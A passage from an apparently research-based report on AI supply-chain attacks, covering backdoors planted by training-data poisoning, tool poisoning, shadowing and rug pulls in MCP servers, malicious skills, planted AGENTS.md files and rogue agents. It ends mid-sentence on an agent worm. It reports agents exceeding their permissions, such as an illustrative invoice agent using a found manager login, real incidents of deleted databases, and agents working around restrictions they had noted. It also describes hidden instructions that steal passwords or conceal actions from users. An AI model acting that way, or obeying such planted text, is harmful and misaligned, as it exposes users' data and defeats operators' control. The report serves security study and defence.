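A date is a convenient trigger because agent software commonly puts the current date in the system prompt, so the attacker needs no access to the victim. A model tested before the chosen year would appear to work properly, and every copy could turn malicious at about the same time once that year began. The experiment does not show how long the attack would last, because the training and test conversations contained no year after 2026.

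Pallakonda and colleagues tested one model family, one trigger and one fixed command. They chose the command partly because small models could learn it easily. A backdoor that adapts its actions to each victim might be harder to install. The researchers could also detect their backdoor by testing the model beforehand and by checking its commands at runtime. Later sections examine both methods.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

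Pallakonda and colleagues next varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately, in 161 training runs on the 4B model. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the training set. Runs commonly reached it from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

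The share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of whether the attack would work. The backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs with 25% to 35% poisoned data, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35% to 45%. Chance also had a large effect near the boundary. In four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, which differed only in their random starting point, the attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The training loss, a measure of error that developers monitor, was almost the same in all four, so a developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data could not have told from it whether the attack had worked.

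The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors had a false activation rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Many of the others issued the malicious command so often without the trigger that a user would soon have had a chance to notice. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to teach the model the command and at least as many clean ones to teach it when not to use it.

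Souly and colleagues had already found, in much larger pretraining experiments, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce random text after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

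The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens altogether. The 13B model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The poisoned documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the larger model's training data. For the 600M model, which normally trained on about 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000. If this share had determined whether the attack succeeded, the attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to poison the larger model.

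The likely reason is that clean data does little to undo what a model learns from poisoned documents. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text. A batch that contains a poisoned document strengthens the connection between the trigger and the target. Clean batches almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken that connection. Adding more clean text mainly increases the time between poisoned batches. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would help offset any dilution. Dilution does have some effect, however. When the team kept training poisoned models on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened.

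They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they tried to produce a model that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

Other experiments have produced quite different numbers, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples with little or no effect | Poisoned examples with a clear effect |
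|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning on τ-bench | Sending out user data | 40 (0% success); 80 (1%) | 100 (97%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning on WebArena | Sending out the user's goal | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99%) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Uploading credentials without mentioning it | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |

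AISLE mentions a still lower figure, from a 2025 study of code models that used about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. There is evidently no universal minimum number of poisoned samples. The experiments suggest that the number needed depends on the model, trigger, target and training method.

Nobody has isolated the cause of the gap between 250 and 750, but several differences probably contribute. Gibberish is easy to produce because almost any random text will do, whereas SilentCall's models had to reproduce a specific command and add it only when the year was 2026. The standards for success also differed. Souly and colleagues looked for a large rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, while Pallakonda and colleagues required the exact attack in at least 90% of cases.

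Larger models may be easier to poison. When Boisvert and colleagues used 200 poisoned traces on τ-bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time with a 3B model and more than 99% of the time with 7B, 14B and 32B models. SilentCall's minimum number of poisoned examples comes from a 4B model, so a larger model might need fewer.

The way the poisoned examples were distributed could also explain part of the gap. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned examples when many of them share a batch. They suggest that its success depends on how many adjustments to the weights involve poisoned examples. Their 250 documents were scattered at random through a very large dataset, so most would have landed in different batches. SilentCall went through 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples twice in batches of 32. This required about 260 adjustments, with an average of seven or eight poisoned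 examples per batch. The two experiments therefore involved a similar number of poisoned adjustments, though this may be a coincidence, given how much else differed between them.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues ended their pretraining experiments before the training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. That later training might erase a backdoor, and they state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

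In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the full sequence from poisoned pretraining data to a working agent. Several of them work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoning was meant to make the agents type a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that script at any time, so a model that had memorised a single command could still deliver new attacks.

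The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned training data. The first imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. The second consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. After all the clean training, the 4B model trained on factual statements issued the command for 92.7% of triggered requests, against 3.2% for the model trained on imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as fact. The documents are also harder to recognise than the conversations, which makes them harder to filter out of training data.

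The trigger in these tests was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so an attacker would not have to plant them. A trigger made of rare punctuation, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, worked for only 10.5% of requests.

Both percentages are based on a looser definition of success than the other success rates in this section. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the percentages don't show how often the agent obeys the trigger in a single run. They argue that this measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. If every request had the same probability *p* of success in a single run, the chance of at least one success in 32 runs would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A result of 92.7% would then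 correspond to a *p* of about 8%, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. The real averages could be higher, because some requests may succeed almost every time and others never. False activations occurred in no more than 0.06% of individual runs.

The success rate increased with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. The largest commercial models are many times bigger, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues at that size.

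The attack almost never worked at lower doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4B model issued the command for 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 runs per request. This was a single training run using the weaker, punctuation trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures are mostly noise. Still, those 2,500 documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make a 13B model produce gibberish. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of how many it takes to plant a backdoor that makes a finished agent run commands.

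A backdoor that is already strong when someone downloads the model may be much more durable. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned some models on data in which a quarter or half of the examples were malicious, then trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench and at 100% on WebArena, while the agents initially became better at their normal tasks. Customising a downloaded model with a company's own trustworthy data therefore may not make it safe.

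An attacker who publishes a finished model also controls its later training. The attack in *Kerkoporta* (2026) uses fine-tuning to implant a backdoor in Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. It also has a reinforcement-learning stage. The researchers tested the attack in three coding-agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

### The lack of confirmed attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights against a real victim. Researchers created all the backdoors described in this section. The evidence of real attacks is therefore weaker than for malicious model files, which criminals have published repeatedly and at least one criminal has made money from.

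The absence of cases is only modest evidence that such attacks are not happening. The two large surveys of Hugging Face, MalHug and Malspark, did not test how models behave, so both would have missed a SilentCall model with clean files. Victims who discovered that their credentials had been stolen might also have no reason to suspect the model, particularly if its replies never mentioned the theft.

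On the other hand, a backdoored agent has to act to do harm, and its commands can leave records. If many popular models were uploading passwords, somebody would probably have traced the traffic to one of them by now. A rare trigger aimed at a single organisation would be much harder to spot. Criminals also have less reason to backdoor a model while a fake repository with a malicious script still attracts thousands of downloads. The computing required is unlikely to deter them for long, since SilentCall's fine-tuning took half an hour on four GPUs.

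## Malicious tools, plugins and skills

An attacker can use an agent's tools to make it give away passwords, without altering its model. Organisations often install tools that strangers wrote. A tool is malicious if its supplier, or someone who has taken over its supply, intends it to work against its users. The same applies to plugins, which bundle several tools and settings into one installation.

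Suppose a company has an office assistant that can read files and send emails. An accountant connects it to an MCP server with a single tool, a currency converter. The tool's description is "Converts an amount from one currency to another at today's rate", and its inputs are an amount and two currencies. The accountant then asks the assistant to convert a 200-euro invoice to dollars.

Even an honest developer's converter could cause harm if it has a flaw such as command injection, which would let an attacker run a program by entering a specially crafted "currency". Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, lists a real flaw of this type in ios-simulator-mcp, a tool for controlling a simulated iPhone. The OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted local requests without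 authentication, so an attacker could send messages and steal files. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* covers a subtler problem in a Slack server that Anthropic used to maintain. Links that the agent posted were fetched automatically for previews, so an attacker who had hijacked the agent could leak data by putting it in a web address.

A currency converter with no flaws could still fetch its rates from a website where an outsider has hidden instructions, which is indirect prompt injection through a legitimate tool. A hijacked agent could also send out the company's accounts using an email tool that works as intended, which makes it a case of a rogue agent rather than a malicious tool.

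Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer intended, which outsiders often cannot establish. A developer who wants to plant a weakness can make it look like a mistake.

### Malicious code behind an honest description

The simplest malicious converter returns the correct answer but also does something else. The model receives only the converter's description and result. Both are accurate, so they contain nothing that would alert the model or the accountant.

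What the code can steal depends on where it runs. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions. A currency converter that runs this way can open files and send them elsewhere without the model's help. If the converter runs on its developer's server instead, it receives only what the agent sends, which should be an amount and two currencies.

Koi Security reported a real attack of this kind in September 2025. An unofficial package called postmark-mcp let agents send emails through the email service Postmark. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the package's developer. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of those were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected.

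The same line of code would have done the same damage in an ordinary email library, because the attack did not exploit the model. An agent may make such an attack harder to notice, since people tend to check an agent's emails less closely than their own.

### Instructions in the description

Tool poisoning does exploit the model. The attacker places instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, such as the explanations of its inputs. Suppose the converter has an extra text input called "note", and its description adds that the agent must first read a certain file of saved passwords and put the contents in the note. The attack then proceeds as follows:

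1. The agent software fetches the description and puts it in the text that the model reads.
2. The accountant asks about the invoice.
3. The model treats the added instruction as part of how the converter works, and reads the password file with the company's own file tool.
4. It calls the converter with the amount, the currencies and the note.
5. The converter returns the correct number of dollars, and its developer now has the passwords.

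Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, explains the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also includes a request not to mention the file, because doing so might upset the user.

Tool poisoning can give the developer of a remote converter a way to get the accountant's files, which malicious code on the developer's server could not reach by itself. The agent has access to those files, and the tool's description can lead it to fetch them.

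A poisoned tool can affect the agent without being called, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools whatever the user asks for. The converter's description could state that company policy requires the agent to change a security setting before it opens any document. If the accountant asks for a summary of a contract, the agent may change the setting first, although the request has nothing to do with currencies. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit tool poisoning. A monitor that watches for suspicious calls to the converter will find none, because the agent has used only the company's own tools.

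The instruction can also be written to take effect only at a particular moment. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". This resembles a backdoor in a model's weights, but the attacker needs only a sentence of ordinary text, with no training.

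**Shadowing** is tool poisoning that changes how the agent uses a different tool. Rashidi built an example in which a unit converter's description tells the agent to blind-copy a certain address on every outgoing email. The agent then adds that address when it calls the company's trusted email tool. The result for the victim is the same as with postmark-mcp, but examining the email tool's code would reveal nothing because the code is clean. In a related attack, a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as one the agent already uses, such as "read_file", so that the agent may call the wrong one.

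### A change after approval

A careful accountant might read the converter's description before connecting the tool. In a **rug pull**, the description is harmless at first, and the developer changes it later. The agent software then fetches the list of tools again, perhaps at the start of the next session, and passes the new text to the model.

An MCP server can notify the agent software that its list of tools is out of date, but as Rashidi points out, the notification is meant to refresh the stored copy. The protocol does not require the user to approve the tools again. Agent software could save a fingerprint of the approved tool description and stop if the description no longer matches, but this would not detect changes to the code on a remote server.

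Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The security company connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to an untrusted one, whose only tool appeared harmless when the user approved it. The untrusted server later changed the tool's description to include instructions about WhatsApp. The agent then used the legitimate server to send the user's message history to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent reads messages after they are decrypted.

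In a second version, the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions, so no malicious server was needed. *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (pratikdhanave, 2025) presents this as the more important result because it applies to any agent that reads messages from outsiders. By the definition above, the tool in this version was honest but returned hostile content. Both versions were demonstrations with no real victims.

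### Differences between the approval screen and the model's text

Many applications ask the user to approve a new server or a tool call, but this helps only if the user sees the relevant details. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues examined the approval windows of Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Both windows included all the inputs to a tool call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. In the converter example, the accountant might see the amount and the currencies but not the stolen passwords, which would be off the edge of the window. People who approve dozens of calls a day are also likely to stop reading them.

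Some text is invisible however far the user scrolls. Hoodlet, writing for Trail of Bits, describes hiding instructions with the codes that control colours and cursor movement in a terminal. Rashidi studied a block of Unicode characters that were originally meant for marking languages and that most programs do not display. The model still receives these characters, because the software that prepares its text does not check whether a character can be displayed.

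In July 2026, Rashidi tested eight ways of delivering malicious text or settings through an MCP server. All eight reached the text intended for the model, and all except the one that used invisible characters appeared on a simulated approval screen. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers, which suggests that the protocol permits the problem and that it is not caused by any single library.

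But Rashidi did not test whether any model would obey the hidden text. Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested invisible characters on real models, and the attack failed in all 209 trials. That study used a different group of characters, so the two studies do not conflict. Invisible text can get past a human reviewer, but neither study shows that models would act on it.

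### How often the attacks succeed

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software monitoring company Dynatrace, ran the largest of these experiments on 22–24 July 2026. They tested whether agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, add any protection beyond the model's own. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 configurations (11 frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

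In each trial, the agent had a legitimate server with tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server with a poisoned tool. A shared folder contained a fake secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and ran a web server to record any contact. They counted an attack as successful if their web server received a request or if the agent issued a tool call that advanced the attack, such as a call to read the secret file or one that included the attacker's address.

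Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks succeeded (22.9%), but the secret reached the web server in only 255 trials (2.8%). The true rate of theft probably lies between these figures. In 1,067 of the successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but did not send anything on. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in that call. In another 290 successful attacks, the agent only read the secret file.

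The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times, but in four of those cases it identified the prompt injection and still followed the instruction.

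Most frameworks made little difference on average. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked tool descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its design rarely completed the outgoing call. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%. Rates for a single model could vary more than the averages, with Llama 4 Maverick's differing by as much as 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar configurations.

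Repeating the whole experiment changed the overall rate by only 0.1 points, so the figures are stable, but two design choices affect how to interpret them. Five of the frameworks could not handle two tools with the same name, so the researchers kept the malicious one, which favoured the attacker. They also did not measure how well each model did its task when no tool was poisoned. A model that is bad at using tools will appear safe, which might explain some of the low rates.

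### Tests of finished products

Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients, the applications people use to access MCP servers, against four poisoned tools. The tools were designed to steal private files, log the user's activity, display a disguised link, and make the agent download and run a script. The tests were run in November 2025 and published in March 2026, so the findings apply to versions that are now a year old.

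Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, five succeeded completely, seven succeeded partly and 16 failed. All four attacks worked on Cursor 1.6.45, a code editor. None worked completely on Claude Desktop 0.14.4. The paper reports these results as success rates of 100% and 0%, but each rate comes from only four attacks, and one of the four on Claude Desktop partly succeeded. The logging tool could not run automatically on Claude Desktop, but the model could still call it if prompted. The script attack is weak evidence of tool poisoning, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to.

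Huang and colleagues' experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used its default selection of several models, so its poor results could be due to the client, the models or both. The researchers also attribute several of the failed attacks to refusals by the model. Shaikh and Montaruli's design is better suited to the question because they ran the same models through every framework. They found that the choice of model mattered more. But a framework is only a component, and a finished product can add its own protections. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, the coding assistant Continue showed a link's real address when the user hovered over it, and two clients that run in a terminal could not produce disguised links.

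### Why the published rates disagree

Li and colleagues report much higher success rates. They used one language model to write poisoned descriptions, a second to judge whether the descriptions looked malicious, and a third to test whether they worked. The first model then revised its descriptions over several rounds. They tested the finished attacks on 548 cases in 12 model settings. The success rate was highest against GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 84.2% for the revised descriptions and 48.2% for descriptions written by people. Against Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, the rates were only 7.4% and 4.3%.

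The study appeared in January 2026, but several of the models it tested were already old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, dates from the first years of ChatGPT, so its result does not reliably predict what a current agent would do.

The age of the models cannot fully explain the gap, because attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 66.7% of the time in Li and colleagues' study and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The automatic revisions were not the cause, since R1 also followed the descriptions written by people 66.0% of the time. A more likely reason is that the attacks asked for different things. Li and colleagues counted a success when the agent called a particular legitimate tool, which the description presented as a routine compliance step. Most of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks involved sending a secret to an unfamiliar address, which a model may find easier to recognise as harmful.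 R1 may also have had more trouble using tools in the second experiment, or the two teams may have used different versions of it.

Wording also affects how often an attack succeeds. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, instructions in Chinese or German that described the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time, while claims of special authority within the protocol succeeded 3.3% of the time.

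The studies also differ on whether more capable models are safer. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen models more vulnerable, with the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B, for example, rising from 28.8% to 69.9%. They suggest that greater capability can make a model more susceptible to poisoned descriptions. One possible reason, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, is that a model trained to follow instructions well may also follow an attacker's. In their own tests, Mistral Large 3 was more vulnerable than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model, but the newest Claude models were the most resistant, so capability alone evidently does not determine how vulnerable a model is. The most plausible cause of the difference is the developer's training against such attacks, although the tests used published techniques, so some models may have seen similar examples in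 training.

### The dispute over responsibility

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports, covering poisoned descriptions, rug pulls and related problems, to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on exactly what a server provides: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft argued that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that Microsoft's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind the Haystack framework took a similar view but agreed to clarify its documentation.

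The companies' argument is reasonable when the server is a program on the user's computer, because a malicious program installed there can read files whether or not anyone checks its description. The argument is weaker for remote servers. People do not normally expect a currency conversion website to gain access to their documents, but connecting it to an agent can give it that access. In practice, the user depends on the model to refuse, and none of the suppliers involved has promised that it will.

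### Skills with a payload in the documentation

A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a particular task. Suppose the accountant installs a skill for converting currencies in spreadsheets, made up of a few pages of advice and some sample code. Its author could include an instruction in the advice to install a "helper" program first. The author could also hide the attack in the sample code, which would look up exchange rates and, a few lines later, send the computer's saved access keys to an address that looks like an internal company service. The agent would then model its own code on the sample and run it, sending out the keys without being told to steal anything.

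Qu, Deng and colleagues tested the second method in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (April 2026). They wrote 81 malicious skills and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand them into a set of 1,070. The payloads were in code examples and configuration templates. They tried every skill on eight combinations of agent program and model, assuming that the user had already installed it.

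The "bypass rate", which ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%, includes cases where the agent wrote the malicious code but did not run it. The agent ran the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of trials. The 2.3% rate came from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Plain written orders never worked on that combination, so hiding the payload in an example helped the attacker slightly.

The choice of agent program mattered much more here than the choice of framework did in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. With the model GLM-4.7, the agent ran the payload in 2.4% of trials in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which at the time relied on the model alone for protection. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 2.3% and 10.7%. Claude Code has its own security checks, so these results are consistent with the view that checks built into an agent program can protect its users.

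Two of the eight combinations crashed or timed out in more than 60% of trials, and Qu and colleagues counted those trials as failed attacks. Codex with GPT-5.4 ran the payload in 3.8% of all trials, but in 9.8% of those that finished. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 ran it in 25.5% of all trials and 72% of those that finished. The rates for finished trials could also be misleading if the skills that caused crashes differed from the rest.

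Short payloads tended to work better. The only skill that succeeded with all three models in Claude Code was a nine-line script that added a download source to the settings of Python's package installer. Developers make such changes for legitimate reasons, and the harm would come later, when the installer fetched a package from the attacker.

Criminals have used agent skills to spread malware. In February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised the skills as useful add-ons and wrote documentation that listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On Macs, this was Atomic Stealer, a known password-stealing program. Koi counted malicious skills, not infected computers. The campaign relied largely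 on deceiving users, so a model that refused every malicious instruction would not necessarily have protected them.

### Planted instruction files

An agent may also follow instructions that nobody chose to install. Coding agents such as Codex and Cursor look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. Developers use this file to explain how a project works, and the agents treat its contents as instructions. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md instead, but since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md when CLAUDE.md is missing, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

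Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how the company found such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent had started a session in that folder and tried to install function-color, a JavaScript package already known to be malicious. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, traced the attempt to the planted AGENTS.md. Its product stopped the installation before any code ran.

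This was a real attempt on a customer's computer, and Forever prevented the harm. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the company could not determine how the file had arrived. Forever showed in its own tests that a website can save a file with a chosen name and contents to the Downloads folder without a click, and that similar files could hijack Codex and Claude Code. The attack from a website is therefore a demonstration, although Forever presents it in the subtitle as something attackers are already doing.

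Malicious software could also have planted the file. NVIDIA demonstrated this route against Codex in April 2026, using a compromised software package that wrote its own AGENTS.md. The attacker could already run code on the machine, but the file also gave them influence over the agent's later work, including the summary where the developer would expect to read about any changes.

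## Rogue agents: hijacked, counterfeit and self-directed

An agent that follows instructions in a planted AGENTS.md file is a rogue agent, because it is acting outside what its operator authorised. Agents can also go rogue in other ways, some of which require no attacker.

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays approved invoices, and one morning it pays a 40,000-euro invoice that nobody has approved. There are at least three possible explanations:

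- **Hijacked agent.** An outsider steered the company's own agent, perhaps with a hidden instruction in the supplier's email or in the description of a poisoned tool.
- **Counterfeit agent.** An attacker placed another agent among the company's trusted ones, where it posed as the invoice approver. The payment agent received a false approval and did its job.
- **Self-directed agent.** There was no attacker. The supplier's email threatened a late fee, so the agent looked for a manager's login, found one in a shared folder and approved the invoice itself.

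The bank statement would look the same in each case, but the company would have to find the malicious text if its agent was hijacked, remove the impostor if the agent was counterfeit, or change what its own agent may do if the agent was self-directed.

In July 2026, security researchers showed that they could create a counterfeit agent on Google's AI platform. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they needed only a single edit permission within a project, and that one compromised agent could then take over all the others there. An attacker would first have to obtain that permission, for example by stealing an employee's account.

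### The definitions of OWASP and Trend Micro

OWASP's entry for rogue agents, as summarised in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, covers compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. It compares them to insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. OWASP evidently also means to include agents that go wrong without an attacker, although this wording seems to leave them out. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the list, they described the entry in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

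The security company Trend Micro (2024) divides rogue AI by cause. "Subverted" rogues work against their intended use because of an attacker, "malicious" rogues are systems that attackers deploy themselves, and "accidental" rogues result from human error or technical faults. These types roughly match hijacked, counterfeit and self-directed agents. The company argues that each type needs a different response. For example, accidental rogues call for close monitoring of resources, and subverted ones call for controls on authorisation and content.

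Two of the matches are inexact. Trend Micro's malicious rogues include programs that steal computing power, which may never pose as a trusted agent. "Accidental" also poorly describes an agent that is blocked, writes that it may lack permission, and continues anyway, as happened in several of the incidents described below.

The definitions also apply different tests. Trend Micro asks whether a system acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity. A debt-collection agent can act against debtors' interests while fully authorised, and an agent that breaks into a server to repair a fault may be serving its owner's interests without authorisation. Authorisation is usually easier to check than interests, because instructions and permissions leave records. Both definitions cover conduct that the operator did not authorise. For a counterfeit agent, "operator" has to mean the organisation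 whose system the agent has entered, since the attacker who built it presumably authorised everything it did.

### Hard cases

The ARTEX agent that published malware on Hugging Face was apparently carrying out its operator's wishes, so by this definition it was a criminal's tool rather than a rogue agent. It would have become a counterfeit agent if its operator had slipped it in among a company's trusted agents. Kranz, in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, goes further and argues that rogue AI does not exist, because the security industry has long dealt with technology that people can use for good or harm. The objection works well for software that follows an attacker's instructions, but less well when no person wanted the harmful action.

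An agent can also take an ambiguous instruction too far. The security company Aikido illustrates OWASP's entry with examples that include a cost optimiser that deletes backups. Deleting backups reduces costs, and the agent presumably had permission to delete files, so access controls would not have stopped it. But few operators who ask for lower costs want their backups deleted. The sensible test is whether the instruction, read with the context available to the agent, ruled out the action. If a careful employee could have made the same mistake, the fault lies mainly with the instruction.

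Even professional testers can leave this boundary unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute asked agents to attack a simulated network, listed several systems as out of scope, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI writes that the institute intended the simulated network to be the boundary. The agents had to infer that other systems on the internet were off limits, even those missing from the short out-of-scope list. OpenAI counts 19 events from the evaluation, two involving its own model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

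If the payment agent misreads a decimal point and pays 4,000 euros instead of 400, it has made an ordinary error in an authorised job. Calling this rogue behaviour would make the term cover every software fault. OWASP cites the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a production database. That could be an ordinary error or rogue behaviour, depending on what the user had told the agent to leave alone.

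One event can belong to two categories. A SilentCall model, for example, is poisoned from the start, and the agent running it becomes rogue when 2026 arrives and it uploads the first password. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI* (2024) treats model poisoning as one way to subvert a system, alongside prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agent therefore counts as hijacked, even though the attacker finished tampering with the model before the company installed it.

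### Evidence about the cause

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that backdoored weights, planted memories, malicious skills and a temporary prompt injection can all produce the same record of tool calls. An investigator can see from the record what the agent did but not why.

Matsuoka writes the probability that an agent takes action *a* as

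*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*),

where θ is the model's weights, *x* is the current input, *e* is the surroundings (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), *m* is memory, and *h* is the harness, the software and settings that run the model. The formula suggests a way to investigate. The company can rerun the task in a sealed copy of the system and change one part at a time. If the unauthorised payment stops when it removes the supplier's email, the likely cause is an injected instruction. If the payment stops only when the company restores an old copy of the memory, someone may have planted an instruction there weeks earlier. If it stops only with a fresh copy of the weights from the original developer, the company should suspect a backdoor. Each test needs many runs, because the same agent can act differently on the same input.

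Identifying a counterfeit agent requires other evidence, mainly a list of authorised agents and a reliable record of which one sent each message. Self-directed behaviour is the hardest to confirm, because the investigator has to rule out every other explanation. A web page that contained a malicious instruction may have changed since the agent read it, and many companies will not have kept a copy of everything in the model's input.

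None of this establishes intent, if a model can have intent at all. Investigators often rely on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, but that text may omit or misstate what produced the action. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour. Automated monitors do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that a flag does not establish that an agent acted contrary to its instructions.

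METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates each case in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of 44 incidents, 25 involved some of both. Whether an agent knew it was exceeding its task has to be inferred, but the evidence is stronger when the agent writes down a restriction and then works around it than when it merely breaks the restriction.

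### How one agent compromises another

A hijacked agent may be able to hijack others. OpenClaw agents can join group chats on services such as Telegram and Discord, where they read messages from people and from other people's agents. Zhang, Wei and colleagues built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) for this setting and describe it in *AgentWorm* (2026), which first appeared in March as *ClawWorm*.

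The worm consists of ordinary language and spreads in a cycle:

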